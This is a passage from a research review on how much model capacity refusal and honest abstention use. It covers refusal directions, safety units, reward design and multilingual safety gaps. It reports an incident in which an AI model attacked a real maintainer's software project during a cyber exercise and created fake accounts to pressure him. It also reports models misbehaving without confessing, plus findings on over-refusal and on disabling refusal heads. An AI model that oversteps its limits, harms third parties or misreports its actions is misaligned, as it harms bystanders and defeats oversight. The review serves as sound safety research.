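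To see what the directions had in common, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. A small core of features appeared in all 11 kinds of refusal, and many others appeared in only one or a few kinds. Suppressing a direction calculated from a mixture of all the kinds stopped 70 to 87% of the refusals tested, while suppressing one calculated from a single kind usually stopped far fewer. Refusal therefore takes up more than one dimension, but probably only a small part of the thousands available.

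### Repurposed units

A behavior that uses few dimensions of its own may rely on parts of the network that also do other work. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, proposed that safety training mostly repurposes such parts. They reasoned that a model able to fulfill a harmful request already has the relevant knowledge, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing, and give it a few standard ways to refuse.

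To test this, they sorted a model's units (neurons and the channels that feed them) by how much their activity varied on safety data and on ordinary data. They then removed groups of units and measured what the model lost. In Llama-2-7B-chat, 1.3% of the units served only safety, 13.3% served only ordinary tasks, 70.6% served both, and 14.8% were redundant. Removing the safety-only units raised the rate of successful attacks from 10% to 66%, while average accuracy fell by 1.3 points. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1.4% of the units served only safety.

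The researchers then compared Llama-2-7B-chat with the pretrained model it came from:

| Role in the pretrained model | Role in the chat model | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | Both safety and ordinary tasks | 67.9% |
| Ordinary tasks | Ordinary tasks only | 13.3% |
| Ordinary tasks | Redundant | 2.8% |
| Ordinary tasks | Safety only | 1.1% |
| Redundant | Redundant | 12.1% |
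| Redundant | Both safety and ordinary tasks | 2.7% |

About four fifths of the redundant units stayed redundant, and nearly all the units that came to be used for safety had already been useful for something else. This suggests that a shortage of idle capacity did not limit refusal, at least in this model, because idle units would seem the obvious place for refusal if it simply needed room.

The shift may have been smaller than it looks. Li and Kim sorted the pretrained model's units only into useful and redundant, because the model had not yet had safety training. A unit that already responded to descriptions of poisoning would therefore count as serving ordinary tasks before the training and both ordinary tasks and refusal afterward, even if it had not changed. Chat training also taught the model to follow instructions, so not every change in the table was due to refusal.

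Refusals can also share a unit with another behavior without taking capacity from it. For example, a unit that detects talk of poisons can help with both toxicology questions and refusals. Refusal would displace something only if the two uses required different responses from the unit, and these measurements cannot show how often that happens.

A separate experiment by Li and Kim shows that the redundant units can learn. They trained only the most redundant 20% of the units in an earlier Llama model to follow instructions. The model improved about as much as a fully trained one on several tests, but less on a broad test of knowledge. They did not repeat the experiment with refusals.

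### How few examples are enough

The amount of safety data a model needs is another indication of how much it has to learn. For models that reason at length before answering, safety datasets have shrunk from 40,000 examples in SafeChain to about 1,000 in more recent sets. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on three of the newer datasets and on samples of only ten examples from each.

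| Training data | Examples | Safe responses, average of three tests | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 100% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% |

The harmless requests in the last column come from XSTest and were designed to resemble harmful ones, so over-refusal would be less common in normal use. Results also varied with the test. On a fourth set of harmful requests, the model trained on all 959 R1-ACT examples still gave harmful answers 40% of the time, compared with 29% for the model trained on ten examples.

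Ten examples cannot describe all the ways a request can be harmful. Xie and colleagues conclude that the training activates knowledge the model already has, which is the most plausible explanation. s1.1-7B may even have learned to refuse before this training. Its developers made it by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave safe responses 82.8% of the time on the same three tests. The ten examples could therefore have partly restored refusals the model had already learned. The number of examples measures how much a model still has to learn, which can be very little even when the complete behavior uses a lot of capacity.

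In the R1-ACT results, going from 10 to 959 examples raised the average for safe responses by 10 points, but it raised the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse by 37 points. The improvement on harmless requests could come from the kind of examples as much as from their number, since the ten examples were all harmful requests while the full set taught the model to assess whether a request was harmful. Adding more examples did little to reduce over-refusal with DirectRefusal, where it was about as high with 1,000 examples as with ten.

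### Harm recognized, refusal suppressed

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that several reasoning models comply with harmful requests even though they are able to refuse. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate how likely the model is to refuse, and applied it at every token as each model read a request and reasoned about it.

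In the models with poor safety results, the estimate rose during the reasoning and leveled off about as high as in models with good safety results. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Models with good safety results had little or no cliff.

They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, mostly in the later layers, that pushed the activations away from refusal. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%. Disabling heads can harm other abilities, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, so they also looked for a way to fix the problem through training. From a safety dataset of about 40,000 examples, they selected the 700 with the largest drop between reasoning and answer. These are the rates of harmful answers on two tests, for two models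 distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Training examples | JailbreakBench, 8B model | JailbreakBench, 7B model | WildJailbreak, 8B model | WildJailbreak, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| 700 selected | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| About 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The selected examples achieved most of the improvement, though the full dataset still left fewer than half as many harmful answers.

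The probe may detect harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse, because its training examples of refusals came from harmful requests and its examples of normal answers came from ordinary conversations. The high estimates during reasoning would then mean only that the model had recognized the harm. Even so, a shortage of capacity for recognizing harm could not explain why these models complied.

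The cliff does not fit neatly into any of the three hypotheses. The models had learned to recognize harm, which is evidence against the idea that they had learned nothing relevant. But the study compared finished models, so it cannot show whether later training suppressed a working refusal or the models had never learned to act on what they recognized.

### Coarse refusal and fine judgment

Most of the small numbers are for a coarse form of refusal, a general readiness to decline. Joad and colleagues strengthened each of their 11 directions in turn and tested the models on 200 requests, half of which called for a refusal. Strengthening any one of the directions made the Gemma model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse, but also at least 93% of those it should answer. Its overall accuracy stayed close to the initial 50%. The directions changed how often the model refused and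 the wording it used, but didn't make it better at choosing when to refuse.

The MLP weights that Zong and colleagues copied had a milder version of the same problem, since they transferred many mistaken refusals along with the correct ones. Fine judgments, such as telling a pharmacist's question about a lethal dose from a poisoner's, also require knowledge of medicine and people's motives. A model needs that knowledge for other tasks, so a count of safety-only weights would miss most of the capacity that stores it.

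A small count is therefore consistent with two different kinds of model. One has a small switch that draws on a detailed understanding of harm, which would be an efficient design, while the other has only the crude rule based on alarming words. Both could have 1.3% safety-only units and a clear refusal direction, and refuse all the obviously harmful requests in a standard test. They would differ on pairs of similar requests where only one is harmful.

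To test whether fine judgment takes more capacity, researchers could compare how many units refusal uses in models that refuse obvious requests equally often but differ on such pairs. They would again need a harmless behavior of similar complexity as a control. None of these studies included one, so nobody can yet tell whether 3% of the weights is unusually little for a behavior like refusal.

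## Honesty and abstention: what training rewards and how often

Every model should refuse to help make nerve gas, which may be why refusal can rely on a small share of a model's weights and a few stock phrases. The honest response to a question can differ between models, because whether a model should give a minor poet's birthday or say "I don't know" depends on whether it has stored the date.

### What abstention has to track

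Suppose a model has seen the birthdays of a million people and stored half of them. Each birthday holds about 8.5 bits, so the stored dates take up about 4.3 million bits. In the worst case, the model would also need a list of whose birthdays it knows, which would take another million bits. If it had stored only a tenth of the birthdays, the dates would take up about 850,000 bits and the list about 470,000. By this measure, being honest about which birthdays it knows could take far more capacity than a rule for refusing.

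A model may not need such a list, though. When it has stored a date, it should give that date most of the probability, and when it hasn't, it should spread the probability over many dates. It could then handle every question with one rule, which is to abstain when no answer stands out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 had this kind of information after pretraining. On multiple-choice questions, the probability it gave an answer closely matched how often such answers were right, a property known as calibration. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, but the model was the same size, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the decline.

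This information is harder to use outside multiple-choice tests. A model can phrase one fact in many ways, which spreads the probability across those phrasings even when the model has learned the answer. It may also have to select between answering and abstaining before it has computed the answer it would otherwise give.

### Errors that more capacity cannot prevent

Kalai and colleagues also derived a lower limit on how often a pretrained model should hallucinate, meaning that it produces a plausible falsehood. They start from a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements are true ones drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

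error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts with the probability that the training distribution gives them. Pretraining should make δ small, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss. If a birthday never appeared in the data, no method can recognize the right date, so a calibrated model that produces dates will often produce wrong ones.

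To estimate how many facts never appeared, the researchers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, the singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With N training examples, and with at least 99% probability,

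error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, |E| is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, the formula gives these limits for a perfectly calibrated model:

| Training examples about birthdays | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | no useful limit |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

The lower limit on the error rate approaches the singleton rate as the data grows. Another result shows that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the limit could not be much higher.

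The number of facts seen once indicates how many others the model never saw. The model may have memorized every fact it saw once, so those aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a model with unlimited capacity would face the same limit. A small model also fails to learn facts that fall below its threshold frequency, so it should abstain more often than a large one trained on the same text.

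The proof assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, that each has only one wording, and that the training data contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that earlier bound becomes vacuous when the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements.

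A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by looking up a fixed set of answers and abstaining on the rest. Either policy would make it badly calibrated as a predictor of its training text, where people seldom write "I don't know" in place of a fact. Pretraining therefore discourages such policies, leaving post-training to teach the model when to abstain.

### Scoring that favors guesses

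Post-training may not teach models to abstain if developers are trying to raise scores on ordinary benchmarks. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit but may rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

On a hypothetical 100-question test, two models can each answer 60 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. The model that always guesses when unsure should get 70 right on average, while the one that abstains gets 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guessing model's expected score falls to 40 and the abstaining model's stays at 60.

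Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
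|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% confidence threshold, but its own formula gives 3. With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing is always worthwhile. With a penalty of 3, a model should abstain if it is 60% sure and answer if it is 80% sure.

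This part of the argument depends on developers choosing models and methods by their benchmark scores, since those scores are not training rewards. Scoring affects training more directly in RL when a program marks answers right or wrong, because the same scoring rule then determines the updates.

### How often the reward arrives

Even a well-designed reward has little effect if the model seldom earns it. Roughly, the push that RL gives to a behavior is

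share of prompts that call for it × how often the model tries it × its reward advantage

where the advantage is the behavior's score minus the average for its group of attempts. In the first four rows of this invented example, the right behavior scores one point more than the alternative, so its advantage shrinks as the model uses it more often.

| Behavior | Share of prompts | How often tried | Advantage | Push |
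|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct math solution | 50% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.105 |
| Abstention, often tried | 2% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.0042 |
| Abstention, seldom tried | 2% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.0002 |
| Abstention, never tried | 2% | 0% | – | 0 |
| Abstention, right-or-wrong scoring | 2% | 30% | −0.14 | −0.0008 |

Because fewer prompts are suitable for abstention, training pushes the model toward it 25 times more weakly than toward correct math. If the model also rarely abstains on those prompts, the push is about 500 times weaker. If it never abstains, the push is zero, however many suitable prompts there are.

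The last row assumes that abstentions score zero and that a fifth of the model's guesses are right. The average score is then 0.14, so abstaining scores below average and RL discourages it. Raising the share of such prompts from 2% to 20% would make this push against abstaining ten times stronger. More examples can therefore help when a correct reward is too rare, but they strengthen the effect of a wrong reward too.

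### Rewarding abstention directly

The obvious correction to a binary reward is a ternary one, which scores an abstention between a right answer and a wrong one. *TruthRL* (2025) gives the example of two attempts, an abstention and a hallucination. A binary reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. A ternary reward favors the abstention by giving it 0 and the hallucination −1.

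Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested several such rewards on multiple-choice medical questions. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer −1, and they varied r, the reward for abstaining. Answering is then worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen 4B abstained |
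|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The pattern is close to what we would expect from the scoring. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so abstaining for a reward of −0.5 had no advantage over guessing. Granite answered about 47% of the questions correctly before training and Qwen about 67%, which helps explain why Granite switched to abstaining at a lower reward. Qwen is larger, but it also comes from a different family and started with better accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The test set also had only about 100 questions.

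Qwen became more honest, but it also withheld many correct answers that it could have given. At a reward of 0.3, its wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3%, and its right answers fell from 65.4% to 48.0%. This was still better than abstaining at random, which would have removed far more right answers than wrong ones.

In the same study, Granite answered "I don't know" to open-ended math problems 0.03% of the time before RL, although the prompt told it to answer only if certain. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight attempts would contain an abstention. After RL with an abstention reward of −0.25, it abstained on 0% of the test problems, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

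Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model before RL on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". The final model abstained on 39% of the math problems. When it answered, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 66% for the model that never abstained, so it had not learned when to abstain. Replacing the answers to questions the model had originally got wrong, instead of random ones, lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered to 39%, possibly because about 60% of the training answers were then abstentions.

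*KARL* (2026) found that RL with a fixed ternary reward can also fail in the opposite way, with the model abstaining too much early in training and never recovering. Many RL methods divide each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division removes the size of the reward difference, so a tiny advantage for abstaining has as much effect as a large one. Once the model abstains on every attempt, all the scores are equal and learning stops. Granite's 100% abstention rate with an abstention reward of 0.3 may be an example. The more selective policy it learned with an abstention reward of 0 would have earned slightly more on average (0.32 instead of 0.30), though the difference is too small to be certain on such a short test.

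A reward that depends on the question may avoid this collapse. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how consistent the model's attempts at the same question are, because a model whose attempts disagree is probably unsure. This method did better than a fixed ternary reward without lowering accuracy, but only on 17 of 31 datasets.

The amount of abstention data also matters. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that ordinary RL made models more likely to answer unanswerable math problems. When such problems made up 10% of the training data, with abstention as the correct response, the models abstained more often and lost little accuracy. At 50%, they could do worse on answerable problems. The effect of a share as modest as 10% suggests that the models could already detect unanswerable problems but had little incentive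 to abstain.

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) rewards honesty separately from the task. After answering a request, GPT-5 Thinking writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for this report depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting to a shortcut, but it still has an incentive to take one. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average.

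### Harm acknowledged, attack continued

An incident in July 2026 showed how far a model's judgment can differ from its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

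To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation with simulated tools (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Models on long tasks often work from a summary of their progress. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

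After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued to attack or prepare an attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

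A broader test used 100 simulated exercises. These are the shares of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
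| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

A simple shortage of capacity does not seem to explain these results. Mythos 5 could identify the harm when asked, so it had learned the distinction. Among the OpenAI models, the more capable ones attacked more often. However, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back, so it may have been less able to attack, which weakens the trend as evidence. GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

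The mistakes in Mythos 5's reasoning are more informative. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, models often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers have such files. All of the invalid arguments favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. If the model merely reasoned poorly, some of its errors should have favored the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did.

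Perhaps the models have a subtler capacity limit and can judge harm or pursue a difficult task, but have trouble doing both at once. A direct question draws a model's attention to harm, but a long technical task may contain nothing that does. The models explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11 to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. If they do have this limit, a larger model given the same training should have a smaller gap between what it says and what it does, but nobody has published that comparison.

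### Wrong reward or rare reward

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored reasoning that let a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supported that reasoning. They call their own evidence indirect because they lack detailed information about how the models were trained. Anthropic reviewed separate incidents and similarly found biased reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

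However, a model could become biased toward finishing the task even if every reward were correct. Suppose nearly all the training exercises had a legitimate solution and only a few required the model to stop. Persistence would then earn far more total reward than restraint, and the model might persist when it should stop. Rewarding restraint too rarely is a different problem from giving an incorrect reward, such as when a checker gives full marks to solutions that break the rules of the exercise.

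The two problems can also combine. Suppose a model is 25% confident on a set of questions. Right-or-wrong scoring favors guessing by 0.25 points, while a one-point penalty for mistakes favors abstaining by 0.5. If only 5% of the questions carry the penalty, guessing still scores about 0.21 points higher on average. Abstaining scores as well as guessing only when a third of the questions carry it. This is why Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks instead of adding a few tests of honesty.

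That calculation assumes the model cannot tell which questions carry the penalty. If it can, it may learn to be honest on those and keep guessing on the rest. Models can recognize unanswerable math problems from their content, which may be why a 10% share was enough to teach them to abstain on those problems. Direct questions about harm are also easy to distinguish from long technical tasks, so a model could learn to answer the questions honestly without learning restraint in its work, much as Mythos 5 behaved.

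There is a fairly strong case that the reward for abstention is wrong, since the scoring rules are public and plainly favor guessing. There is also evidence that abstention is rare. Granite almost never tried to abstain on math problems, and RL did not change that even though the reward favored abstaining over a wrong answer. The evidence for a shortage of capacity is weaker. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) compares a smaller and a larger model in each of five families, using what appears to be the rate at which a model answers when it should abstain. The larger model had a lower rate in four families, for instance 13% for Qwen 9B and 38% for Qwen 4B. But the rate was 38% for Ministral 14B and 25% for Ministral 3B. Size may help, but these models also differ in how their developers trained them.

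To tell the explanations for the attacks apart, a developer could add training exercises that have no legitimate solution and reward the model for stopping. If the only problem was that restraint was too rare in training, a moderate number of these exercises should also improve behavior on other kinds of long tasks. If checkers elsewhere in training still reward rule-breaking, behavior should improve only on exercises that resemble the new ones. The later Anthropic models attacked much less, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so their results don't establish whether better rewards or greater suspicion reduced the attacks.

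## Comparisons of refusal across model sizes and languages

If limited capacity weakens refusal, small models should be worse than larger ones from the same family at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and refusal should be weakest in the languages with the fewest safety examples. Researchers have looked for both patterns in existing models, but few of their comparisons isolate the effect of capacity.

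A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so comparisons also need its refusal rate on harmless ones. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) define selectivity as the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Selectivity is zero for a model that refuses everything or nothing. Having both rates also helps show whether a larger model has better judgment or is only more cautious. More caution should raise both rates, while better judgment should raise the rate for harmful requests and lower it for harmless ones.

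### Sizes within a family

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both rates in 21 open models. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on newly generated prompts, basing the harmful ones on records of real AI incidents and the harmless ones on Wikipedia. The two studies used different prompts, so the rates below are comparable only within a family.

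| Model | Study | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Al Hasan and Biswas | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Al Hasan and Biswas | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Al Hasan and Biswas | 0.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | Al Hasan and Biswas | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | Al Hasan and Biswas | 0.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Al Hasan and Biswas | 3.7% | 0.5% |
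| Llama 3.3 70B | Al Hasan and Biswas | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Deniz and colleagues | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Deniz and colleagues | 0.3% | 14.5% |

Only the DeepSeek pair clearly fits the capacity explanation, with the larger model making about half as many mistakes of each kind. The smallest Qwen model made so few mistakes that the larger ones had little room to improve. In the Llama and Gemma pairs, the larger model refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe answers, which looks more like a difference in caution than in capacity.

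The Gemma result also depends on the test. On the new prompts, the 1B model was more selective, scoring 90 points to the 27B model's 85. On older, fixed tests, the 27B model led by about 87 to 78 because the 1B model refused many more harmless requests. Deniz and colleagues read some of the 27B model's answers and found that it often gave an ethical warning followed by the harmful content in full. The 1B model may have been too weak to do the same. It gave false answers to more than half of the factual questions in another part of the study, and a useless answer to a harmful request can count as safe.

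Other differences between the models make even the DeepSeek pair hard to interpret. Both models were distilled (trained on the outputs of a larger model), but they started from different Qwen models, the smaller of which specialized in math. The two Llama models belong to different releases. Llama 3.3 70B was also the main judge, so it graded its own answers. Across models, its scores correlated closely with a second judge's for over-refusal (0.99) but much less for harmful answers (0.36).

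If developers' choices matter more than capacity, refusal rates should vary by developer and release, with no steady trend by size. Broader surveys mostly find this. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and found no consistent effect of size. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 78% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 405B with only 56%, though the 1B model is not independent of larger ones, because Meta made it by pruning an 8B model and training it on larger models' outputs. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Llama 2 13B wrongly refused 87% of prompts in a task about offensive language. After Meta changed its training, the slightly smaller Llama 3 8B refused 23%, and later Llama 3 versions refused almost none.

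The refusal rate measured for a closed model may include requests blocked by a separate filter. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals, and found that a filter blocked 17.4% of requests while the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the filter and is not evidence about the model's capacity.

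### The same training at different sizes

Zhang and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. They took pretrained models that had not had safety training and fine-tuned each one on the same kind of mixture, with 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from their own dataset, which pairs harmless but alarming prompts with answers that explain which interpretations are safe. This removes differences in how much safety training the models received, but not differences in their pretraining.

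| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered at least in part | School math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 95.5% | 95.6% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 99.2% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.4% | 97.1% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |

The larger models did slightly better on both harmful and harmless requests, as expected if capacity matters. A model with half a billion parameters made the right choice about 95% of the time, but solved only half as many math problems as a larger model from the same family. On these tests, small model size hurt refusal much less than math. However, the tests may be too easy to show how much size affects refusal, and the harmless requests came from the same dataset as the training examples.

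The same study shows that inability can look like restraint in a test. When the researchers fine-tuned the models only on reasoning examples, with no added safety data, the smaller Qwen model handled 82% of the harmful requests safely and the larger one only 45%. On harmless requests, the smaller model scored 71% and the larger 97%. The smaller model was probably worse at giving useful answers of any kind, rather than having learned more restraint from this data.

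*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared kinds of safety example in models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Examples that explicitly stated a refusal made even the larger models refuse more harmless requests, while those that gave only the reasons for declining led to the fewest such refusals.

### Refusal rates by language

The differences between languages are much larger. Aziz and colleagues translated harmful and harmless requests into 23 languages and sorted them by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. High-resource languages, such as English and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of the archive, while low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Amharic, each make up less than 0.1%.

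| Harmful requests refused | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource languages | 85.6% | 83.5% | 94.5% | 87.9% |
| Low-resource languages | 28.8% | 32.5% | 70.3% | 43.9% |

Medium-resource languages averaged 78.9%, so most of the decline was among low-resource ones. The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages on average, but this rate varied widely by model and language. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate for any low-resource language, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Gemma, in contrast, refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili and 1% of harmless ones.

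These models are all about the same size, so the number of parameters can't explain Gemma's advantage. The cause might be its pretraining data, its safety training or distillation from a larger model.

The amount of text available in a language does not fully predict how often a model complies with harmful requests in that language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 10% of harmful requests in Thai but 25% in Japanese, which is far more common on the web, and 29% in Korean. Meta lists Thai as a supported language for this model but not Japanese or Korean, so the difference may reflect where Meta concentrated its safety training. Qwen 2.5 7B complied at similar rates in all three languages, between 21 and 23.4%. But language support is not the whole explanation, because Llama complied with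 only 3% of harmful requests in Dutch, which Meta also does not list.

The gaps can also be much smaller. Government AI institutes from several countries tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Human reviewers found that the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. On privacy questions, English scored up to 14 points below the best other language. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's safety scores hardly differed among seven languages. All seven are widely written, though, so the result does not show how the model would do in Yoruba or Tajik.

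Poor understanding of the request is the most important confounder in comparisons across languages. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 0 to 2% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 25 to 38% in low-resource ones. These figures exclude irrelevant replies, which made up 18 to 35% of replies in the low-resource languages and almost none in the others. If poor understanding explained the whole difference, models should also fail at harmless tasks in the low-resource languages, and many of their apparently harmful answers should be useless. Measurement errors can also distort the comparison. Vij and colleagues found more gibberish in the less common languages, and their AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu.

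### Pretraining or safety training

To find where the gap comes from, Shen and colleagues translated the same safety examples into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. They trained Llama 2 7B on these examples, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and compared the resulting models with Meta's chat version. The table shows the share of relevant replies that were harmful.

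| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Fine-tuned on all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| Reinforcement learning on all ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

The pretrained model was about equally unsafe in every language, and the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages opened during safety training. Because the researchers used the same number of safety examples in each language, a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the gap. They concluded that pretraining had included too little text in the low-resource languages for the model to benefit from safety training. The reward model that scored answers for reinforcement learning was also weaker in these languages. It identified the better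 of two answers 49% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 63% in high-resource languages.

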